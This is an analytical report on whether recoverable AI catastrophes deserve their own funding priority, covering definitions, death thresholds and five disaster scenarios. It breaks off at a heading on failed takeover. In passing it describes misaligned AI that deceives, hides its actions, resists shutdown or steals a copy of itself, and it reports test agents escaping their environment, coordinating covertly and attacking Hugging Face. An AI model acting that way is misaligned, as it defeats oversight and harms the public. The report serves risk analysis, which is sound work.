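# Recoverable AI catastrophes and whether they deserve their own priority

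## The decision and the terms it needs

A recoverable AI catastrophe is a very large disaster that AI causes or makes possible, and after which humanity can still regain its prospects. Some writers call such disasters sub-existential. They are more severe than the everyday AI failures that harm particular people or firms, but less severe than outcomes from which humanity cannot recover. Anyone who spends money or staff time on the dangers of AI has to decide, openly or by default, how much to spend on recoverable catastrophes.

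Suppose that a small group uses an AI system to design a virus, and the resulting pandemic kills 50 million people in two years. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) gives that figure as the low end of its range for deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic. Vaccines then arrive, the outbreak ends, governments survive, and later generations can still choose the world's course. Now suppose that the AI systems running much of the economy and the armed forces stop obeying the people nominally in charge. Nobody dies in the first year and food keeps reaching the shops, but no election, court or army ever again changes what those systems do. The pandemic has a far higher death toll, but under the field's most common definitions, only the takeover is an existential catastrophe.

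### Existential, global and recoverable

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, for an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential"; the post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives both this wording and his later one. The clause about potential is important for AI because it covers futures in which people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent endpoints: extinction, a collapse from which survivors can never rebuild, and a loss of human influence over where civilisation goes, possibly amid material prosperity. These can overlap, and avoiding one doesn't guarantee avoiding the others. For example,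 a society might rebuild its industry after a collapse but never regain that influence.

A global catastrophe is serious harm on a world scale. Authors set different minimum numbers of deaths or amounts of damage, and some set none. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* gives no figure, defining global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Under the same statute, existential risk means only human extinction, which excludes the bloodless takeover described above. A federal official and a philosopher could therefore agree on every detail of that scenario and still classify it differently. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call risks catastrophic if they threaten huge populations but allow eventual recovery, and existential if they don't allow recovery. Their "catastrophic" is close to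 "recoverable" as defined here, whereas "global catastrophe" in its wider sense includes both recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes.

A recoverable catastrophe can still be severe, because "recoverable" describes the prospects of humanity as a whole, not those of the people who die. Recovery can be slow, and it need not bring back the institutions that existed before. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a collapse lasting centuries may be recoverable if people keep or can regain the capacities a viable civilisation needs.

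Stopping a disaster is also different from recovering from it, and a catastrophe is recoverable only if people can eventually do both. The phrase "loss of control" is common in writing on AI risk and covers both recoverable and permanent cases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer, and people could take back control only at enormous cost or not at all. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases into two types. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can contain it, perhaps at enormous expense, while "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, with extinction as the main example. But the playbook's measure of persistence covers only how hard it is to halt the harm, not how hard it is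 to recover from it. It compares halting the harm to interrupting a line of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones up again.

### Judging permanence before and after the fact

Whether a disaster is recoverable depends on what happens after it, often long after. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) examines the difficulty this creates and distinguishes definitions based on how things turn out from those based on how things stand when the event occurs.

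On an after-the-fact definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what immediate, painless extinction would destroy. The definition is simple, but nobody can apply it with certainty at the time. Even if an AI-backed dictatorship seizes the whole world and seems almost sure to last, it might fall early, in which case its rise was never an existential catastrophe. The definition can also count a trivial act as an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes the timing of later events, which changes who is born, and if a descendant of one of those people founds a permanent tyranny, the help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this slightly strange but harmless, since nobody could have foreseen the outcome or acted on it.

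A before-the-fact definition replaces value with expected value, the average over possible futures with each weighted by its probability. Write E for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is whatever counts as "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90 per cent and allows that 50 per cent would be reasonable too.

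As an invented example, suppose that E is 100, E(X) is 0, a failure to recover would leave nothing of value, and the direct loss of life is small enough on this scale to ignore. If the pandemic leaves a 5 per cent chance that civilisation never recovers, expected value drops to 95, a loss far too small to qualify. In Greaves's case "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a global tyranny has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, so expected value drops to about 1 and the event qualifies at either value of α. A war that left a 60 per cent chance of no recovery would reduce expected value to 40, so it would qualify with α at 50 per cent but not at 90.

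The two kinds of definition differ most clearly if people overthrow the tyranny despite having only a 1 per cent chance. Under the after-the-fact definition, the tyranny was a terrible but recoverable catastrophe, not an existential one. Under the before-the-fact definition, it was an existential catastrophe, and its overthrow was what Greaves, following Ord and Cotton-Barratt, calls an existential eucatastrophe, a turn for the better on the same scale. Humanity can therefore recover from an existential catastrophe only under the before-the-fact definition.

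The before-the-fact version has the advantage that planners must act on the odds they face. But using it without qualification blurs the contrast between "existential" and "recoverable". Greaves illustrates a further problem with a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of suffering people within one century, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could equal that of extinction, even though nothing about the disaster is permanent. Greaves notes that requiring permanence, as Bostrom's definition already does, would exclude such cases. This report adopts that requirement, so size alone never makes a disaster existential. "Recoverable" refers here to whether the future in fact allows recovery, and before the event planners can only estimate the probability that it will.

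Recovery shows that a catastrophe was recoverable, but short of extinction, no amount of waiting can show that one is permanent. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, failure to recover by a given date shows only that recovery has not happened yet. A claim of permanence therefore needs to explain why recovery is no longer possible. For a related reason, Beckstead avoids the labels "global catastrophic" and "existential", which depend on distant consequences that are very hard to predict, and sorts events by death toll instead.

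The loss also need not be visible when it occurs. In another of Greaves's cases, "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world with AI that makes its rule unbreakable, but only the inner circle knows that it is unbreakable. Everyone else organises resistance and rationally hopes to win, until they learn the truth years later. If we simply update the probabilities on that news, expected value collapses on the day of the discovery, so the discovery counts as the existential catastrophe. Greaves instead prefers counterfactual imaging, which tracks what an event would bring about and ignores what it is merely evidence for. The discovery does not bring about the lock-in, so the takeover counts as the catastrophe, which matches intuition. Stix and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI in particular, that loss of control may happen so gradually that nobody can say when it occurred.

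Confusion over definitions usually shows up when two analysts give the same probabilities for every outcome but disagree about whether an event is existential. Asking each analyst for the chance of permanent loss, instead of the label, either resolves the disagreement or shows that it is about more than definitions.

### Misaligned AI, misuse and accident

What causes a disaster is a separate question from whether it is permanent. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. It may give false information, hide its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing those goals, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The extreme case is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will.

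Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, against its developer's wishes. The system may work exactly as designed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help. The engineered pandemic above is another example.

In an accident, the system causes harm without knowing that it will, and nobody wants the harm. Shah and colleagues call these cases mistakes. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

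Shah and colleagues add structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and which could not have been prevented by changing only one of them. They also warn that causes can combine. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal a copy of itself. The cause of a catastrophe does not determine whether recovery is possible, since misuse could produce a permanent dictatorship and a misaligned system could attempt a takeover and fail.

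The causes do affect how far one kind of safety work can substitute for another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a more obedient system also obeys people with bad aims. If they are right, spending an entire budget on misalignment could make some recoverable disasters more likely.

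### Three policies

A funder, government or AI developer has limited money and a limited number of capable people. It can treat work on recoverable disasters as a by-product of preventing extinction, as a separate programme, or as its main concern.

Under the by-product policy, effort goes to preventing extinction and other permanent losses, and any protection against smaller disasters is a welcome extra. In 2015 Beckstead associated an extinction-first view with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and part of the effective altruism movement. This view holds that the very long-term future outweighs every other moral consideration and that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes a similar statement from 2023, in which hundreds of prominent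 signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They placed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not say what priority an AI disaster short of extinction should have.

A separate programme would give recoverable disasters their own budget, staff and measures of success. The funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, came close to this by focusing on both extinction events and lesser global catastrophes, though Beckstead treated AI as the most debatable case. The essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* urges the same funder to look beyond misaligned AI to nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or worse.

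Hardly anyone quoted in this debate explicitly puts recoverable catastrophes first. Critics such as Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie come closest. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, they warn that a focus on extinction may keep people from dealing with the disruption AI causes now. But they are concerned with present-day harm to society, which need not involve millions of deaths, so their position is close to putting recoverable catastrophes first but not quite the same.

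Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democracies cannot base catastrophe policy on this view, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much higher spending on preventing catastrophes. A government could therefore have good reason to prevent a disaster whether or not the loss would be permanent, though this does not rank recoverable disasters above extinction.

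The choice can be broken into parts. Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of an existential outcome that involves a civilisation-scale catastrophe as

p × (1 − Q),

where p is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability that humanity, given the catastrophe, avoids every permanent endpoint. If p were 10 per cent and Q were 90 per cent, the result would be 1 per cent. They add a second term for permanent losses that arrive without any such catastrophe, for instance through a slow surrender of decisions to machines. A high Q weakens one reason for a separate programme, the danger that disasters become permanent, but leaves the harm of the disasters themselves untouched. Before choosing a policy, then, a decision-maker has to answer the following questions.

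1. How many deaths, or how much damage, should a disaster involve before it counts?
2. Which AI disasters could be that large and still leave humanity able to recover?
3. How likely is each level of harm?
4. Does severity come in degrees, or would an AI disaster that got past the first defences tend to run all the way to extinction?
5. Could survivors rebuild once the cause had passed, as it does when a pandemic burns out?
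6. Could they rebuild while the AI that caused the disaster was still active and perhaps working against them?
7. By what routes could a disaster that looked recoverable end in permanent loss?
8. Would a smaller disaster lead people to prepare for a larger one?
9. How much does recoverable harm weigh against permanent loss under different moral views?
10. Does concern with extinction really draw money and attention away from other harms?
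11. How should a funder, a government or a developer divide its effort in the light of the answers?

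## Choosing a threshold of deaths or damage

A threshold makes sense only in relation to what will be done once a disaster passes it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked whether dangerous technologies could justify drastic steps such as mass surveillance or a world government. He argued that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. He therefore set his threshold short of extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The threshold can be lower for milder steps. A government that only wants companies to report incidents can set it quite low, since a report takes little effort. A funder considering giving recoverable AI disasters their own staff and budget needs a threshold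 somewhere in between.

### The lines in use

Later writers often start from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), which gives two reference points. A disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, is clearly not a global catastrophe. One that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage clearly is, even if some region escapes unharmed. Bostrom and Cirkovic left the range in between vague because they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2009) instead gave roughly the upper figures as the definition. A pandemic that killed 5 million people would fall short of Baum's definition, whereas Bostrom and Cirkovic left such cases open.

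Other authors define the threshold as a share of the population. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), written for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, sets the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth of humanity, or an event with "a comparable impact", as quoted by ScienceAlert. The foundation also uses 10 per cent, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). Atkinson proposed 25 per cent in 1999. Open Philanthropy gave no number and referred to deaths amounting to "a significant fraction of the world's population", or disruption far outside historical experience.

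In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues needed a scale that 272 experts could apply to 24 AI risks. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The scale's top level, "catastrophic", begins at 1 million deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage.

Two documents show how low the threshold for a catastrophe can be set. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

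To compare these thresholds, suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks the computers that run hospitals and power grids in several countries, killing 20,000 people and doing $300 billion of damage. The table below applies each definition to this attack, using rounded figures of 8 billion for world population and $120 trillion for yearly world output.

| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Implied dollars per death | Does the invented event count? |
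|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion, property only | 20 million | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | About 100 million | Yes |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | 100,000 | Yes, but only on damage |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, clearly below | 10,000 | $10 billion | 1 million | Above this point |
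| Bostrom and Cirkovic, clearly above | 10 million | $10 trillion | 1 million | Below this point, so undecided |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | 10 per cent (800 million) | "Comparable impact" | None | No |
| Bostrom | 15 per cent (1.2 billion) | World output down by over half for more than a decade (about $600 trillion) | About 500,000 | No |
| Atkinson | 25 per cent (2 billion) | None | None | No |

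### What a death is worth in dollars

The fourth column divides each damage figure by the death figure beside it. Anyone who applies an either-or threshold treats the two harms as equally serious at that rate, although nobody in the table proposed it as the value of a life. The rates differ by a factor of a thousand. Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of loss, or $200 million per death.

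The rate used to convert damage into deaths determines whether the invented attack looks mainly like an economic disaster or a human one. At $100,000 a death, its $300 billion of damage is equivalent to 3 million deaths, and the 20,000 actual deaths hardly affect the total. At $1 million a death, the damage is equivalent to 300,000 deaths. At $100 million, it is equivalent to only 3,000, and the actual deaths make up most of the total.

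An either-or rule also does not add the two kinds of harm. A war that killed 9 million people and destroyed 9 trillion dollars of property would miss both of Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper figures, although at their implied rate of one million dollars per death it is as bad as 18 million deaths. Analysts can avoid this by stating a rate and adding the two, or by reporting deaths and damage separately. Separate figures are safer when readers are likely to disagree about the rate.

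### The Delphi severity scale

The scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts covers ten kinds of harm. Three of them are enough to show how it works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
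| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The exchange rate between dollars and casualties falls from about 1 million dollars per casualty at the top of level 3 to 10,000 dollars per death at the top of level 4. Level 5 originally began at 10 billion dollars, but six experts who tried out the draft while thinking aloud objected that this was too low. Some AI-related risks, including cybercrime, already cost more than that every year. The team raised the threshold to 100 billion dollars and left level 4 unchanged, so a loss of 50 billion dollars now falls in no level. They knew about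 the gap but judged that a sixth level would burden the experts more than it would help.

Level 5 has no upper limit, which is a bigger problem for this decision than the gap. A pandemic that kills 2 million people gets the same rating as human extinction. Any probability that experts assign to "catastrophic" harm on this scale therefore combines recoverable disasters with existential ones.

### Numbers or shares

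A threshold set as an absolute number of deaths suits the view that each death matters equally, whenever it happens and however many other people are alive. For judging the prospects of recovery, a share of the population is better, because what survivors can rebuild depends partly on how many remain.

The choice of threshold determines which historical events count as global catastrophes. Bostrom and Cirkovic list more than ten events that killed over 10 million people, including the Taiping Rebellion, the two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Hardly any would pass a 10 per cent threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, well below that threshold. HuffPost reports that the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed closer to one person in six. That would put them above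 10 per cent and just above Bostrom's 15 per cent, but below Atkinson's 25 per cent. The engineered pandemic in the previous section kills 50 million people, about 0.6 per cent of today's population, so a funder who adopts a 10 per cent threshold would not count it as a global catastrophe.

Measuring deaths as a share of the world's population can also obscure how badly a region was hit. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived.

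### Which deaths, and over how long

If a threshold has no time window, people can add up chronic harms until they cross it. One of the Delphi experts doubted that ordinary mitigation could keep the cost of discriminatory AI below 20 billion dollars a year. Over the study's five-year horizon that comes to 100 billion, the threshold for "catastrophic", even though no single event would have looked like a catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic saw the same problem in counting historical catastrophes, because the number depends on how one divides up "various misfortunes and chronic conditions". SB 53 avoids the problem by requiring a single incident, which works for an explosion or a cyberattack but less well for a harm with many small causes. The forecasting site Metaculus takes a middle course by setting a time window. Its threshold is a fall in world population of at least 10 per cent within five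 years.

Indirect deaths can make up most of a catastrophe's death toll. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that for many kinds of disaster, much of the damage comes from second-order effects on social order. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one model in which a nuclear war between India and Pakistan kills over 2 billion people, mostly through the famine that follows when soot blocks sunlight, and another team's work that predicts much less soot. A threshold that counts only direct deaths would exclude the famine. If indirect deaths count too, whether the war passes a 10 per cent threshold depends on how much soot it would produce, which climate modellers have not settled.

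Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the disaster, are the most practical measure. They include patients who die because a hospital has no power, and estimating them doesn't require tracing each death to its cause. The choice of measure can change whether a disaster passes a threshold. For 2020 and 2021, the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths from the Covid-19 pandemic, compared with about 5.4 million reported deaths. Only the excess-death estimate is above Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper point.

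### How much of the harm is due to AI

An AI system rarely causes a disaster alone. SB 53 requires that the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the harm, but does not specify how large the contribution must be. One expert in the Delphi study asked whether the panel should be rating absolute harm or the difference from a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some of these patients die waiting. But if the realistic alternative were an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get, blaming all those deaths on the formula would exaggerate its effect.

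The full death toll of an AI-enabled disaster determines whether it passes the threshold, but the value of safeguards depends on how much AI raised the risk. Suppose that a terrorist group has a 2 per cent chance of causing a pandemic with 50 million deaths, and that access to an AI system raises this to 5 per cent. If the pandemic happens with the system's help, all 50 million deaths count towards the threshold. But the expected harm that safeguards on the system could prevent is 3 per cent of 50 million, or 1.5 million deaths. A budget that assumes they could prevent the full 5 per cent, or 2.5 million deaths, overstates their value by two thirds.

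### Harms without a body count

A loss of democracy might kill few people and cost little money, so a threshold in deaths and dollars would miss it. The Delphi team therefore described political harms separately at each level. Their scale puts global authoritarian lock-in at the same level as 1 million deaths, though the team suspects it belongs nearer to 100 million. That level also groups a democratic collapse that later generations could reverse with a lock-in that they could not.

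A threshold doesn't have to be a number. Bostrom and Cirkovic sort risks by scope, from one person to all future generations, and by intensity, from barely noticeable to deadly. A worldwide tyranny can then qualify whatever its death toll, because it is global and does serious harm. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, would count a disaster that governments and companies together cannot control, or a failure of critical global systems, as well as a large and sudden fall in population. These tests suit AI well, since a system that escapes control may do most of its damage by disrupting institutions. But they leave more room for disagreement than a death toll does. Two people could agree that a power grid is failing and still disagree about whether a "critical global system" has failed.

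The least bad solution is a separate political criterion with its own units, such as how many people have lost the power to change their government and for how long. Converting that loss into deaths would make the calculation look more precise than anyone could justify.

### The dispute over "catastrophe"

Some people who work on AI safety dislike the word "catastrophe" because they think it is loose enough to cover a bank losing $500 million, and so obscures the difference between an expensive failure and the end of humanity. That loss is too small to qualify under SB 53, which sets its damage threshold at $1 billion. But the objection does apply to the Delphi scale, which classes both a $500 million loss and a disaster that kills 900,000 people as "severe".

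Defenders of the word say it lets people agree on precautions without first settling whether AI could cause extinction. They add that an AI system unable to do the smaller harm could not do the greater one either, so work on preventing the first also helps prevent the second. This is plausible for deliberate attacks. A system that cannot break into a bank is unlikely to overpower an army, which is a good reason to test for the lesser ability. But permanent loss can also happen without an attack. Sienicki and Sienicki count the slow surrender of decisions to machines as a separate route, and it does not require an AI system to have any destructive ability.

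The argument does not work in reverse either. A program that designs viruses could help to kill millions without being able to take over the world. And a misaligned AI that could do both might avoid causing the smaller harm until it was ready to cause the larger one, so the absence of smaller harms would prove little. The defenders have shown that some tests can cover both kinds of harm, but not that the two belong in one class.

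### A line for this decision

A funder choosing among the three policies could reasonably start with a threshold of 1 million excess deaths within five years of the disaster's onset. The SB 53 threshold would fill a separate programme with accidents that regulators, insurers and courts already handle, while a 10 per cent threshold would exclude almost every disaster that a policy aimed only at extinction might neglect. If the funder also wants a damage figure, Bostrom and Cirkovic's implied rate converts 1 million deaths to 1 trillion dollars. The invented cyberattack would then fall below both thresholds, which is a drawback of this choice, and a government responsible for the affected hospitals might well set its threshold lower.

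Above the threshold of 1 million deaths, several bands are more useful than a single category: 1 to 10 million deaths, 10 to 100 million, 100 to 800 million, and more than 800 million. They distinguish a disaster on the scale of the 1918 flu pandemic from one that kills a tenth of humanity, and they let the funder compare estimates made with different thresholds. Saeri and colleagues warn against directly comparing their probabilities with those from a forecasting tournament that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, 800 times higher than theirs.

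A funder can check for a badly chosen threshold by moving it. If changing it from 1 million deaths to 10 million, or to 100,000, would reverse the funder's choice of policy, the funder should justify the threshold before relying on conclusions that depend on it.

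## Listing the AI disasters that could be large yet recoverable

No AI incident in 2025 or 2026 killed anything close to a million people, so any list of recoverable AI disasters is hypothetical. People have seen only the first step or two of several sequences of events that could lead to one. Writing out each sequence, from first failure to mass harm, lets readers check which steps have already occurred and helps funders see where to intervene.

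### A pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI help

This chain starts with a person or small group that wants to kill many people but lacks the knowledge to do it. An AI system supplies some of that knowledge. The attackers produce a pathogen and release it, and it spreads from person to person before doctors recognise it. Infection causes most of the deaths, and more people die as hospitals fill and their staff fall ill. A laboratory could also start the chain by using AI to design a pathogen for research and then accidentally releasing it.

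The evidence for the first link comes mostly from tests of AI models. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the nearest thing to an official international assessment, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent that July. This is weak evidence, because failing to rule out a danger doesn't show that it exists. A model may also answer difficult laboratory questions correctly while the person asking remains unable to do the work.

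Before a pathogen is released, the main limit on an attacker is the lab work, which takes equipment, materials and skill. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can also refuse suspicious orders. After a release, the damage depends, as in any pandemic, on how soon doctors notice the outbreak, how much people can avoid one another, and how fast companies can make vaccines. The disaster would become permanent if it left too few people to rebuild, or if a government used the emergency to take powers that nobody could ever remove.

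### Cyberattacks and errors that disable power, payments or hospitals

An attacker finds weaknesses in software that many organisations share, breaks in, and shuts down or corrupts the systems behind an essential service. At first, most people suffer only inconvenience. If the outage outlasts the backups, deaths mount as hospital generators run out of fuel, water pumps stop, and shops cannot take payment or order food. To kill a million people, an outage would probably have to last for weeks across a region of many millions.

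The evidence for the first link is much stronger here than for pandemics. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress how powerful its model is, but the examples it published are real flaws that the software's maintainers have since patched, and these are harder to dismiss than a high test score.

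By autumn, attackers were using AI tools of their own. On 24 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. A week later, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC was responding to two AI models having solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, although the testers had planted no flaw for them to find.

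On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had used AI against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI of any kind. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

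These warnings describe faster and cheaper versions of familiar attacks. The NCSC found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, that their AI tools were noisy enough to detect easily, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It added that future tools might be stealthier. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

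Withdrawing a tool does little once attackers have it. Artex, an open-source AI program for testing security, came out in July, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It was no longer on the code-hosting site GitHub after 8 October. ThreatRoundup reports that a later count found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and professional testers.

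The later links are mostly forecasts. In its annual review, the NCSC judged it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, locking up systems until the victim pays. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, also describes the review's case study of a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's security service. If the attack had worked, 500,000 people could have lost power. Constantin doesn't connect it with AI, and the outage would have been far smaller than one needed to kill a million people.

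AI could also disable essential services without an attacker. In Shah and colleagues' example, an AI agent burns out one transmission line, but an error in a system that ran many grids could black them all out at once. The closest precedent so far did not involve AI. Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that a cybersecurity firm's faulty software update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices worldwide. Most services were running again within days.

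Operators can limit the damage from either cause if they keep offline backups, can run equipment by hand and don't all depend on the same software. An attacker who wants a ransom also has a reason to leave the victim able to recover. Permanent loss would require more, such as equipment being destroyed faster than a damaged economy could replace it, followed by a collapse from which survivors never rebuilt.

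### A war that AI starts or speeds up

The weapons in this scenario already exist, and AI affects the decision to use them. One version begins with a false alarm like the one in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. An AI system that combined many sources of intelligence could make a similar error more convincing, and officers would have less time to question the warning if their military had automated part of its response.

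Another version begins with a real attack that the victim blames on the wrong country. The victim retaliates, the accused country strikes back at what it sees as an unprovoked attack, and each government hands more decisions to machines, fearing that the other side's machines will act first. The fighting causes the first deaths, but if the war goes nuclear, famine may cause most of the rest, as in the India–Pakistan model that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes.

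An incident in July 2026 showed how long it can take to identify an AI attacker. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main attack began on 8 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that the attackers were its own agents. Hugging Face could wait for that answer, but a government whose power grid had failed during a border crisis might not be able to.

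States are also likely to make more such attacks. According to Constantin, the NCSC expects China, Russia and other countries to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028, and considers China the best placed to use it against critical infrastructure. The evidence for this scenario is still indirect, because it supports the claim that AI will make hostile acts more frequent and harder to trace but does not show whether leaders would go to war over them.

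Leaders can limit the danger by waiting, checking a second source or calling the other side. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though their statement included no means of verification. If war begins, the damage depends heavily on whether the war stays conventional. The damage could become permanent if the survivors could not rebuild, or if the victor used AI to impose a world regime that nobody could overthrow.

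### A cascade of failures among many AI systems

Each system in this scenario may do roughly what its owner wants. Suppose AI agents handle purchasing for most food companies and a port closes after a storm. Every agent orders extra stock to protect its own company. Agents managing freight then raise their prices, and agents managing credit stop lending to companies that are short of cash. Shops in poor countries, which can't outbid the others, run out of food first. If staff have lost the skill to take over, or can't tell which system to correct, a shortage that should have lasted a week could become a famine. This is what Shah and colleagues call a structural risk, because no company could have prevented it alone.

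A short cascade has already happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push US share prices down by about 9 per cent, and they regained most of the loss within roughly half an hour. The programs involved were far simpler than today's AI agents. Regulators responded by introducing automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. Similar pauses could limit a cascade elsewhere, as long as someone has the authority to impose them and goods can still move in the meantime.

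The Hugging Face incident is further evidence that AI agents can start to interact without anyone intending it. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, identified 1,200 agents that had turned a file-sharing system into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages there. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. A risk estimate based on testing the agents one at a time would have missed the behaviour that mattered most. But the agents all came from one developer and were working on related tasks, so the incident is weaker evidence of how agents from rival companies would affect one another.

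A cascade is in principle the easiest of the five disasters to stop, because nothing involved is working to keep it going. It could still lead to permanent loss if people depended on the systems so heavily that they restarted them every time and gave up a little more control with each repair.

### A failed AI takeover

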